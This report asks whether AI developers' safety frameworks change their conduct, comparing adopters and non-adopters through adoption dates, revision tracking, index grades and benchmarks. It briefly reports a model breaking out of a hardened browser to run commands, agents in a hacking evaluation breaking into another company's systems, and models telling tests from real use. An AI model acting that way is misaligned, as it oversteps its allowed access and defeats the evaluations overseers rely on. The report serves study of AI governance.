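# Comparing AI developers with and without safety frameworks as a natural experiment

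## What is being compared, and what would make it a natural experiment?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what it will do if it finds them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review backed by several governments, most steps that developers take to manage such risks are still voluntary. Developers have therefore differed in whether and when they published a framework. Adopters, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published one in 2023 or 2024, late adopters did so in 2025 or later, and non-adopters have published none. If frameworks change what developers do, firms that have one should behave differently from firms that do not, but the groups might also differ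 for other reasons.

### What a safety framework contains

Most safety frameworks start from capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do that would pose a severe risk unless the developer added protections. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons.

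Developers then need evaluations, which are tests that show how close a model is to a threshold. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses each new frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability) before its first outside release. It also sets an "alert threshold" short of the real one so that a model does not cross the real one between rounds of testing. A weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so testers are supposed to give the model the tools and computing time that a determined user would give it.

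If a model comes too close, the framework calls for safeguards. Some limit misuse by customers, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, blocking those requests with filters, and monitoring accounts. Others protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without any of those limits.

Most frameworks also include conditions for holding a model back. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Anthropic currently promises to delay development and deployment if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong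 argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The last element is governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks that the framework is followed. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed its procedures.

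OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in late summer 2026 shows how these parts work in practice. A model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule this out for Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Further tests settled the question when Astra, among other things, broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. By 1 September, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, according to *Path to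 Astra* (2026). In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). It had planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

### How frameworks began

The idea of a safety framework dates from 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, proposed "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at the opening of the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies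 had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), asks companies to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, plan how to stay below them and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all. Only three of the sixteen already had a detailed policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By December 2025, four more companies had signed the commitments and twelve developers had published a framework. The commitments were voluntary, but California's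 Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework.

### The causal question

What does a developer do with a framework that it would not have done without one?

In causal inference, the framework is called the treatment and the developer's conduct is the outcome. The counterfactual is what the same developer would have done over the same period without a framework. The framework's effect is the difference between the outcome and the counterfactual, but nobody ever observes the counterfactual. For example, OpenAI had a framework in August 2026, so researchers can't observe what it would have done then without one.

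The Astra case shows why this matters. OpenAI tied its restrictions of 7 August to the Critical threshold. But shortly before, AI agents running one of its hacking evaluations had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for slowing down, and the company links a two-week pause in some of its training to the break-in. OpenAI's actions are consistent with several accounts of what it would have done without a framework. It might well have paused after such an incident anyway. It might also have restricted a model this good at hacking to protect its customers and reputation. Or, with no written threshold or public promise, it might have released Astra in August.

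A safety framework might make a developer more careful, or it might show that the developer was already careful. Anthropic describes its policy as a "forcing function", meaning that public goals push a company to do safety work it would otherwise struggle to prioritise because the work can conflict with immediate commercial aims. If this causal claim is right, persuading a reluctant developer to adopt a framework should make that developer more careful. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says that adoption should ideally be "a strong and reliable signal" of how likely a developer is to notice danger and react to it. Adoption could be a reliable signal without changing behaviour, because careful developers may be the ones who choose to adopt. In that case, pressing a careless developer to adopt a framework would do little to make it safer. Both accounts could be partly true,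 and both predict that adopters will look safer than non-adopters, so finding such a gap does not by itself favour either.

We cannot observe what adopters would have done without a framework, so the usual approach is to estimate it from the conduct of non-adopters. This works only if the two groups are alike in everything else that matters. A confounder, meaning a factor that influences both adoption and safety practice, would bias the estimate. Fear of catastrophe among founders is an obvious candidate, because founders who fear it are more likely to write a framework and more likely to hire people to attack their own models before release. Money is another, since a rich company can afford both the policy staff and the testing. Either would produce a gap between the groups even if the frameworks did nothing.

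The treatment also varies between developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies published by December of that year. All twelve cover safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing. Cohere's policy deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, whereas Anthropic's focuses on catastrophic risks.

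Frameworks also change over time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. A study that records only whether a developer has a framework treats all these frameworks as the same. If strict frameworks change conduct and loose ones do not, the average effect across them will understate the effect of the strict ones.

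### Households that did not choose their water

In a natural experiment, something outside the researcher's control divides cases into groups almost at random. Because nothing about the cases themselves decides which group they fall into, confounders end up spread roughly evenly across the groups, as they do with random assignment in a medical trial.

The classic natural experiment comes from London's cholera epidemic of 1854. John Snow, a physician, believed that cholera spread through drinking water, while many of his colleagues blamed foul air. In parts of south London, two companies had laid pipes down the same streets. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company took its water from the Thames at Battersea, where the river carried the city's sewage. The Lambeth Company had moved its intake upstream, to cleaner water, in 1852. Neighbours in similar houses therefore drank different water, often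 because a landlord or an earlier tenant had chosen the supplier years earlier. Snow wrote in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855) that residents fell into two groups "without their choice, and, in most cases, without their knowledge". Over the first seven weeks of the epidemic, he counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, and 37 per 10,000 supplied by Lambeth. Income, crowding and air differed little between the two sets of houses, so the water was by far the most likely explanation.

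The Lambeth Company chose to move its intake, and it may have been better run in other ways too. That does little to weaken Snow's comparison, because he compared households, which had no part in the decision. With safety frameworks, the developers that decide whether to adopt one are also the ones whose conduct is under study. If every family on Lambeth water had chosen its supplier after reading about cholera, those families would also have washed their hands more often, and their lower death rate would be much weaker evidence about the water's effect.

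The Seoul deadline is the closest thing to an outside push in the early history of frameworks, since governments helped set it and it fell on the same date for every signatory. Even so, companies chose whether to sign and then whether to keep the promise. The sample is also small. Snow had tens of thousands of houses on each side, while the world has perhaps two or three dozen developers of highly capable models, so one unusual firm can move its group's average. Developers also watch one another. Anthropic (2026) writes that it wanted its policy to be an example others could draw on when writing their own, and where that happened, a rival without a framework may have changed its conduct too.

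Developers chose for themselves whether to adopt a safety framework, so comparing adopters with non-adopters is not by itself a natural experiment. The comparison can support a causal conclusion only with added evidence about why each developer adopted when it did, or about what changed afterwards.

### Three outcomes

"Safety practice" can mean several things, and a framework might affect some but not others. The Seoul commitments list managing risks, being accountable and being transparent as separate outcomes. A comparison between developers can usefully separate what a developer publishes, what it does internally, and how its models behave when outsiders test them.

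Publications are the easiest outcome to count. They include system cards, which developers issue with their models to report on capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. But publications also overlap the most with the treatment, because frameworks can themselves require publishing. Anthropic's policy requires a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and the Seoul text calls for signatories to be open about how they carry out their commitments. If adopters publish more, part of that difference is the framework itself rather than a separate effect of it.

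A framework should first affect a developer's internal conduct, such as whether tests happen on time, whether anyone monitors the model during training, and whether a worrying result delays a launch. Outsiders rarely see any of this and depend on what the company tells them. Anthropic, reviewing its first year under its safety policy, admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that its monitoring had not covered every training and inference run in which models used tools. Comparing firms by the lapses they admit would make the most open developers look the most careless, because a developer without a framework has no deadline of its own to miss and little reason to mention late testing.

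The behaviour of released models avoids that problem, because testers can put the same requests to an adopter's model and a non-adopter's without relying on either company's word. This is easiest with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities may go unnoticed. Differences in capability also complicate the comparison. Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk for further development and release, so its framework may require no extra safeguards for a weak model. A fair test of how frameworks affect model behaviour therefore has to compare models that are similar in capability and strong enough that a framework would have required extra safeguards.

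## Which developers have a safety framework, and since when?

By early December 2026, thirteen developers had published a safety framework. Twelve of them had done so by February 2025, if a draft from xAI counts, and METR listed the same twelve at the end of 2025. The thirteenth, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published its framework on 3 December 2026.

Most of the dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which gathered every public version of the first twelve frameworks. In the last column, signatories include companies that joined the Seoul commitments later.

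| Developer | First framework | Latest version | Seoul signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 19 September 2023 | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI (US) | 18 December 2023 | Version 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite under way in August 2026 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (UK/US) | 17 May 2024 | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Yes |
| Naver (South Korea) | 17 June 2024 | Version 2.0, 7 July 2026 | Yes |
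| Magic (US) | 2 July 2024 | First version | Yes |
| Meta (US) | 3 February 2025 | Version 2, 7 April 2026 | Yes |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 6 February 2025 | First version | Yes |
| Microsoft (US) | 8 February 2025 | February 2026 | Yes |
| Amazon (US) | 9 February 2025 | First version | Yes |
| xAI (US) | Draft 10 February 2025, final 20 August 2025 | 30 June 2026 | Yes |
| Cohere (Canada) | 11 February 2025 | First version | Yes |
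| Nvidia (US) | 17 February 2025 | First version | Yes |
| DeepSeek (China) | 3 December 2026 | First version | No |
| Mistral (France), Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI (China), Inflection (US), Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) | None known | None | Yes |
| IBM (US), Samsung (South Korea) | Related documents only | None | Yes |
| Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance (China) | None known | None | No |

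Seven developers published their first frameworks within fifteen days of one another in February 2025. Four of them did so in the week before the Paris summit opened on 10 February, the deadline set in Seoul. These seven count as late adopters because five other developers had published in 2023 and 2024, but most of them met their own commitment on time or nearly so.

### The developers without one

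In METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from about the end of 2025, six signatories had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai. The other fourteen of the twenty signatories are IBM, Samsung and the twelve that published frameworks.

The evidence on what these six have done since is uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, reports that Z.ai had no published framework and advises Mistral to publish a full one. An undated table from the same institute appears to list Z.ai's framework as published and partly in force. Some of the table's entries rest on companies' survey answers, so Z.ai may have been referring to an internal document. For 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute,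 the best evidence is that Zhu still counted twelve developers with published frameworks in September 2026. But Zhu was tracking versions of known frameworks, so the count could miss a little-noticed policy from one of these four.

Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments and had published no framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Moonshot and ByteDance are not among the twenty signatories, and neither METR nor Zhu lists a framework from them. Chinese developers also have their own industry commitments, separate from the Seoul ones.

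Moonshot has made a narrower promise. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aims not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Like a safety framework, the promise includes a risk and a consequence, but it has no test for deciding when a model is too capable to release with open weights.

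DeepSeek's new policy goes further, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sorts the company's unreleased models into three risk tiers and sets out how releases are approved, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek built its reputation on open-weight models, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the policy restricts when the company may release a model's weights. A study whose data end in November 2026 should treat DeepSeek as a non-adopter throughout. In a study that runs into 2027, DeepSeek becomes a late adopter with a clear starting date, so it is no longer available as one of the most prominent non-adopters.

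### Why yes or no is too crude

Whether a developer has a framework is partly a matter of judgement. METR leaves out IBM, which summarised its existing AI governance without a policy on severe risks, and Samsung, which published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. It includes Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, the three developers whose policies METR found to lack capability thresholds.

The frameworks also cover different risks. When METR compared them in December 2025, G42's covered biological threats and hacking, and Meta's covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's covered all of these, plus harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. If Google DeepMind tested a model for its ability to speed up AI research and Meta did not, Google DeepMind's framework might well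 explain the difference, but a yes-or-no variable for having a framework would be "yes" for both companies.

A developer may also have a safety framework that it has not published. Zhu notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. If researchers count a developer with an unpublished framework as having none, they will tend to underestimate the effect of having a framework, though they may still correctly measure the effect of publishing one.

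### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The team worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management, and adapted its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four parts of equal weight:

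- identifying risks
- analysing them and deciding how much risk is acceptable
- reducing them
- governance, meaning who decides and who checks

Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. One criterion, for example, is whether the developer states the most risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another did it for the rest, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

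Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Without any new ideas, a developer that matched the best existing score on every criterion would score 54% under the same weights, three times the median. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best practices would score 75%. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit.

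The totals are low partly because developers are judged against safety practices that nuclear power and aviation built up over decades. For comparing developers, the differences between scores matter more, and Anthropic's score is more than four times Cohere's.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of each framework and gave no credit for system cards or research papers. They warn that this can underrate a careful company that writes little down and overrate one that promises much but doesn't follow through. But scoring only the text is an advantage for a causal study, because a score that also counted conduct would partly measure the outcome, and its correlation with conduct would prove little. The Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks have this problem. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D− without having published a framework, while xAI, which has published one,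 received a D. The institute says the two Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

There are other reasons to use the SaferAI scores with care. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Rankings also depend on what is being rated. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's commitments were more explicit. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers on a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Finally, six of the twelve developers have published a new version of their framework in 2026, so their scores describe older versions. Anthropic's 34%, for instance, is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions.

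### Revisions that readers cannot see

If every developer listed its changes, a researcher could update the scores after each revision. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether they do. The collection contains 43 files, including replacements published without a new version number. Seven of the twelve developers have published at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by these seven, which gave 710 cases to code.

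A commitment here is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however weakly. Zhu called a change material if it altered one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or trigger
- who has to act
- how binding the wording is
- what the developer will disclose
- what follows from a given result

Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or an announcement. xAI made four of the twelve revisions and published no account of any of them. The other eight contained 392 material changes. The developers' accounts clearly identified 140 of these. For another 134, the accounts mentioned the right group of commitments but not what had changed or in which direction. The accounts did not indicate the remaining 118 at all.

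Zhu's strict standard counts both vague and missing cases as silent, which gives (134 + 118) / 392, or 64%. The lenient standard counts only missing cases, which gives 118 / 392, or 30%.

Google DeepMind gave a vague account of the changes in version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025. One threshold had referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped the figure and referred only to acceleration "from historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions but did not mention removing the figure. OpenAI gave no account of one change in its second version. The first version had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The second leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentions this.

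Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Under the strict standard, developers failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment. Under the lenient standard, the gap nearly disappears (33% and 30%). The evidence that developers identify loosening less often than tightening is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they loosen their frameworks.

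The 64% figure is also more reliable than the 30%. Zhu was the only human coder and used Claude models for the first pass and for the checks. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Readers evidently disagree about how vague an announcement can be and still count. Both figures exclude five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit, which no other developer in the collection does.

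### What this does to the dates

A before-and-after comparison needs the date the treatment started and, if it stopped, the date it ended. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether frameworks lead developers to allow more outside testing. OpenAI had a firm commitment to outside testing from December 2023 until April 2025 and a discretionary one afterwards. A researcher who relied on OpenAI's list of changes would treat the commitment as continuous. If outside testing fell after April 2025, the researcher would wrongly count the fall as evidence that the commitment did not work.

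Different versions of a framework can share the same version number. In March 2025, Meta changed the text of its framework but kept the number 1.1. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available, while the new text covered only those that would exceed them. Two researchers who downloaded version 1.1 a month apart could therefore have frameworks with different scopes.

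The starting date can be just as uncertain. xAI's framework could be dated from its draft in February 2025 or its final text that August. Other signatories had known since May 2024 that they would have to publish a framework, and some may have begun new tests while they were still drafting. In that case, part of the framework's effect came before publication, and a study that dates the framework from its publication would miss it.

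Events can also change a developer's framework and its conduct at the same time. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and the early warnings about Astra. In the same weeks, OpenAI was expanding the monitoring of its models, at a computing overhead of about 20%. If OpenAI looks more careful after the new version appears, the rewrite may not be the reason.

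### Three ways to code the treatment

The simplest way to code developers is by whether they have published a safety framework. Anyone can check this, and it suits studies of whether publishing any framework is associated with safer conduct.

A quality score suits the question of whether stricter frameworks go with safer conduct. A researcher could use the percentages from Stelling and colleagues and give zero to developers with no framework. Cohere, at 8%, would then score closer to Alibaba than to Anthropic. The weakness is that someone has to read and score each new version of a framework.

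Researchers can use adoption dates to compare early adopters with late ones, and to compare a developer before and after it publishes its framework.

The table below applies all three, with scores above 20% counted as high.

| Developers | Published? | Quality score | Date of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | High (34%, 33%) | Early |
| Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver | Yes | Low (20%, 11%, 10%) | Early |
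| G42, Meta | Yes | High (24%, 21%) | Late |
| Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere | Yes | Low (18%, 18%, 16%, 16%, 8%) | Late |
| DeepSeek | Since 3 December 2026 | Not yet scored | Late |
| Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and the other non-adopters | No | Zero | Never |

Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver are among the leaders by date but not by score, while G42 and Meta are among them only by score. Google DeepMind's classification is especially sensitive to the cut-off, because lowering it from 20% to the median of 18% would put the company in the high group. DeepSeek counted as a non-adopter under every coding until December 2026.

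Early adoption is a poor guide to a framework's strength. The five early adopters average 22%, and the seven late adopters with scores average 17%. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the early average drops to 14%. Only those two companies are in the most heavily treated group under all three codings, so a finding that holds under every coding could still be about Anthropic and OpenAI rather than about frameworks.

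## How large is the gap in safety practice?

The broadest scorecard of AI developers grades them from F (0 points) to A (4 points). In its summer 2026 edition, the five companies with a safety framework average 1.78 and the four without one 0.64. But the scorecard partly grades the frameworks themselves, and the gap falls to about half a point in the domain that covers harm. When outsiders try to break the models' safeguards, those of Anthropic and OpenAI often hold up better than those of all other companies, including others with frameworks.

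### The AI Safety Index

The scorecard is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence mostly from system cards, research papers, company policies and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. The seven outside experts each graded the domains they knew best and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

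| Company | Safety framework in June 2026? | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 |

The two averages differ by 1.15 points, roughly the distance from just below a D− to a C−. Most of the gap comes from the three early adopters, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which average 2.32. The two late adopters, Meta and xAI, average just under 1, about a third of a point above the companies without a framework. xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba, which had no framework.

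The choice of companies also affects the gap. The institute looked for developers of the most capable models, so the index leaves out seven of the twelve developers that had frameworks at the time. The omitted developers include Cohere, Naver and Magic, whose frameworks scored lowest in Stelling and colleagues' ratings. If their safety practices are as weak as their frameworks, including them would lower the adopters' average. Among companies without frameworks, the institute kept DeepSeek even though it had none of the ten most capable models at the time of selection. The institute also requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and Mistral is the only European one. DeepSeek and Mistral have the lowest scores, but some of their distance from the leaders may reflect weaker models, which need fewer precautions.

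### Counting the framework as its own effect

The institute built the index to rate companies, so it counts having a good framework as a safety practice. Using the index to measure what frameworks cause is therefore circular, because the treatment is part of the outcome. One of the six domains grades the frameworks directly. The Information Sharing domain includes an indicator for keeping the Seoul promise to publish a framework and another for signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires one. In the Governance domain, reviewers gave credit for whistleblowing policies that cover breaches of a framework.

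The institute gives numerical scores only for the overall result, but converting the letter grades to points gives a rough gap in each domain. The gaps below use unrounded averages.

| Domain | Average with a framework | Average without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.94 | 0.35 | 1.59 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.60 | 0.18 | 1.43 |
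| Information Sharing | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Existential Safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current Harms | 1.48 | 1.03 | 0.46 |

The gap in Safety Frameworks is more than three times the gap in Current Harms, the domain meant to measure outcomes. Converting the letter grades to numbers is imprecise because the institute appears to round down. For example, xAI's overall score of 0.65 becomes an F, which converts to zero. If the domain grades work the same way, the true gap could be about 1.1 to 1.9 in Safety Frameworks and almost nothing to about 0.8 in Current Harms. These ranges do not overlap, so rounding does not explain why the gap is larger in Safety Frameworks.

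Dropping the Safety Frameworks domain only reduces the average gap across domains from 1.22 to 1.15, in converted letter grades. Adopters also score higher in the other domains, most of which depend heavily on what companies disclose.

The largest gap is in Risk Assessment, where all four companies without a framework received an F. This category concerns tests that companies have carried out, which is the kind of conduct a framework should change. But reviewers learn about those tests mainly from system cards, so a company that tested its model and kept the results private would look the same as one that did no testing. The institute acknowledges this problem, and also says that it cannot check individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

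The survey adds to the imbalance because four of the five companies with a framework completed it, but only one of the four without one did, Z.ai. OpenAI and Google DeepMind described in their answers how much access they gave outside testers, how long the testers had, and who could publish the results. Reviewers had no such details for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

Companies can have reasons other than a framework to disclose safety information. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to summarise the role of outside evaluators when they release a new frontier model. A company might also disclose more without adopting a framework. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI and Z.ai had both shared more about how they assess risks, though only xAI had a framework.

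Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk. That position could favour companies that write at length about such risks, but the reviewers don't seem to have been lenient with companies with safety frameworks. They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause, and the institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

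### What the companies report doing

A simpler comparison is to use the evidence behind the grades to count how many companies in each group report a given practice. The count still depends on what companies disclose, but it avoids the reviewers' weighting and leaves out the frameworks themselves.

| Practice | With a framework (of 5) | Without (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Names outsiders who tested its flagship model before release | 4 | 0 |
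| Runs a bug bounty that covers its AI products | 5 | 0 |
| Has published its whistleblowing policy | 2 | 0 |
| Has published a specification of how its models should behave | 2 | 0 |
| Ran a controlled trial of how far its flagship model helps people cause harm | 0 | 0 |
| Had independent experts review its own safety evaluations | 0 | 0 |

Outside testing is the most informative of these, because an outside tester can contradict the company. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute early versions of Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI lists several testers for GPT-5.5, including the British and American government institutes. Google DeepMind and Meta also name theirs. xAI's system card for Grok 4.1 lists no outside testers. Among the companies without a framework, Z.ai told the institute that it had not commissioned any such testing, and the other three have said nothing publicly. Four companies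 with frameworks therefore name outside testers and none without frameworks do, but the true gap may be smaller because those three may have used testers without disclosing it.

The counts also don't capture differences in quality. OpenAI said that its outside testers finished only after employees had been using the model widely, whereas Meta's testers finished before broad internal use. xAI pays for reports of ordinary security flaws but not for reports about its models' behaviour, while Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many forbidden requests.

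OpenAI's case also shows that a company's conduct can be only loosely connected to its framework's text. A year after its framework made outside evaluation discretionary, OpenAI still had one of the longest lists of outside testers. Something other than a written promise kept the practice going, such as habit, customers' expectations, or the wish to keep up with Anthropic.

The last two rows show no gap because no company reported either practice for the models under review. Anthropic had run controlled trials in which people attempted biology tasks with help from the previous version of Claude Opus, but it did not repeat them for the version the index covers. Companies with frameworks may well test more, but no company, with or without a framework, had outside experts verify its tests and its interpretation of the results for these models.

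### Harms and benchmarks

The Current Harms domain comes closest to measuring outcomes. The institute says the domain covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Its nine indicators include four sets of benchmarks, a record of serious incidents, military use, user privacy, watermarking, and protection against customers who retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

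With nine companies, the result depends heavily on which ones are included. The gap in this domain is 0.46, but it rises to 0.83 without xAI and falls to 0.11 without Mistral, both of which received an F. With so few companies, a test of statistical significance would tell us very little.

The benchmarks separate the groups only weakly. HELM Safety, from Stanford University, combines five tests of how models handle harmful requests, jailbreaks and social bias. AIR-Bench, which Stanford also runs, uses 5,694 requests that regulations or company policies would forbid and measures how many the model refuses. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, privacy, fairness and similar qualities. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, averages six tests of misuse, deception and overconfidence, with lower scores being better. None of the four had results for Meta's model.

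| Model | Framework? | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Yes | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Yes | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | Yes | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (Alibaba) | No | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
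| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | No | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large | No | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Models from companies without a safety framework came first on two of the four benchmarks: Alibaba's Qwen on HELM Safety and Z.ai's GLM on AIR-Bench. Mistral, which also has no framework, came last on all four. Without it, the two groups' averages on HELM Safety, AIR-Bench and TrustLLM would be close or reversed. Only the Center for AI Safety's index, where lower scores are better, shows a clear advantage for adopters, who averaged 45.5 against 60.1 for the other companies. Even on that index, Gemini, whose developer Google has a framework, did worse than both Qwen and GLM.

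A model can score well on AIR-Bench by refusing too much. GLM had the highest AIR-Bench score but scored only 0.46, far below any other model, on the part of HELM Safety that tests whether a model balances caution with helpfulness. Gemini's averages on the two benchmarks don't match the scores they summarise. Its HELM Safety average appears to leave out a zero on the social bias test, and its AIR-Bench average is lower than all four of its category scores. Correcting both averages would move Gemini down on HELM Safety and up on AIR-Bench.

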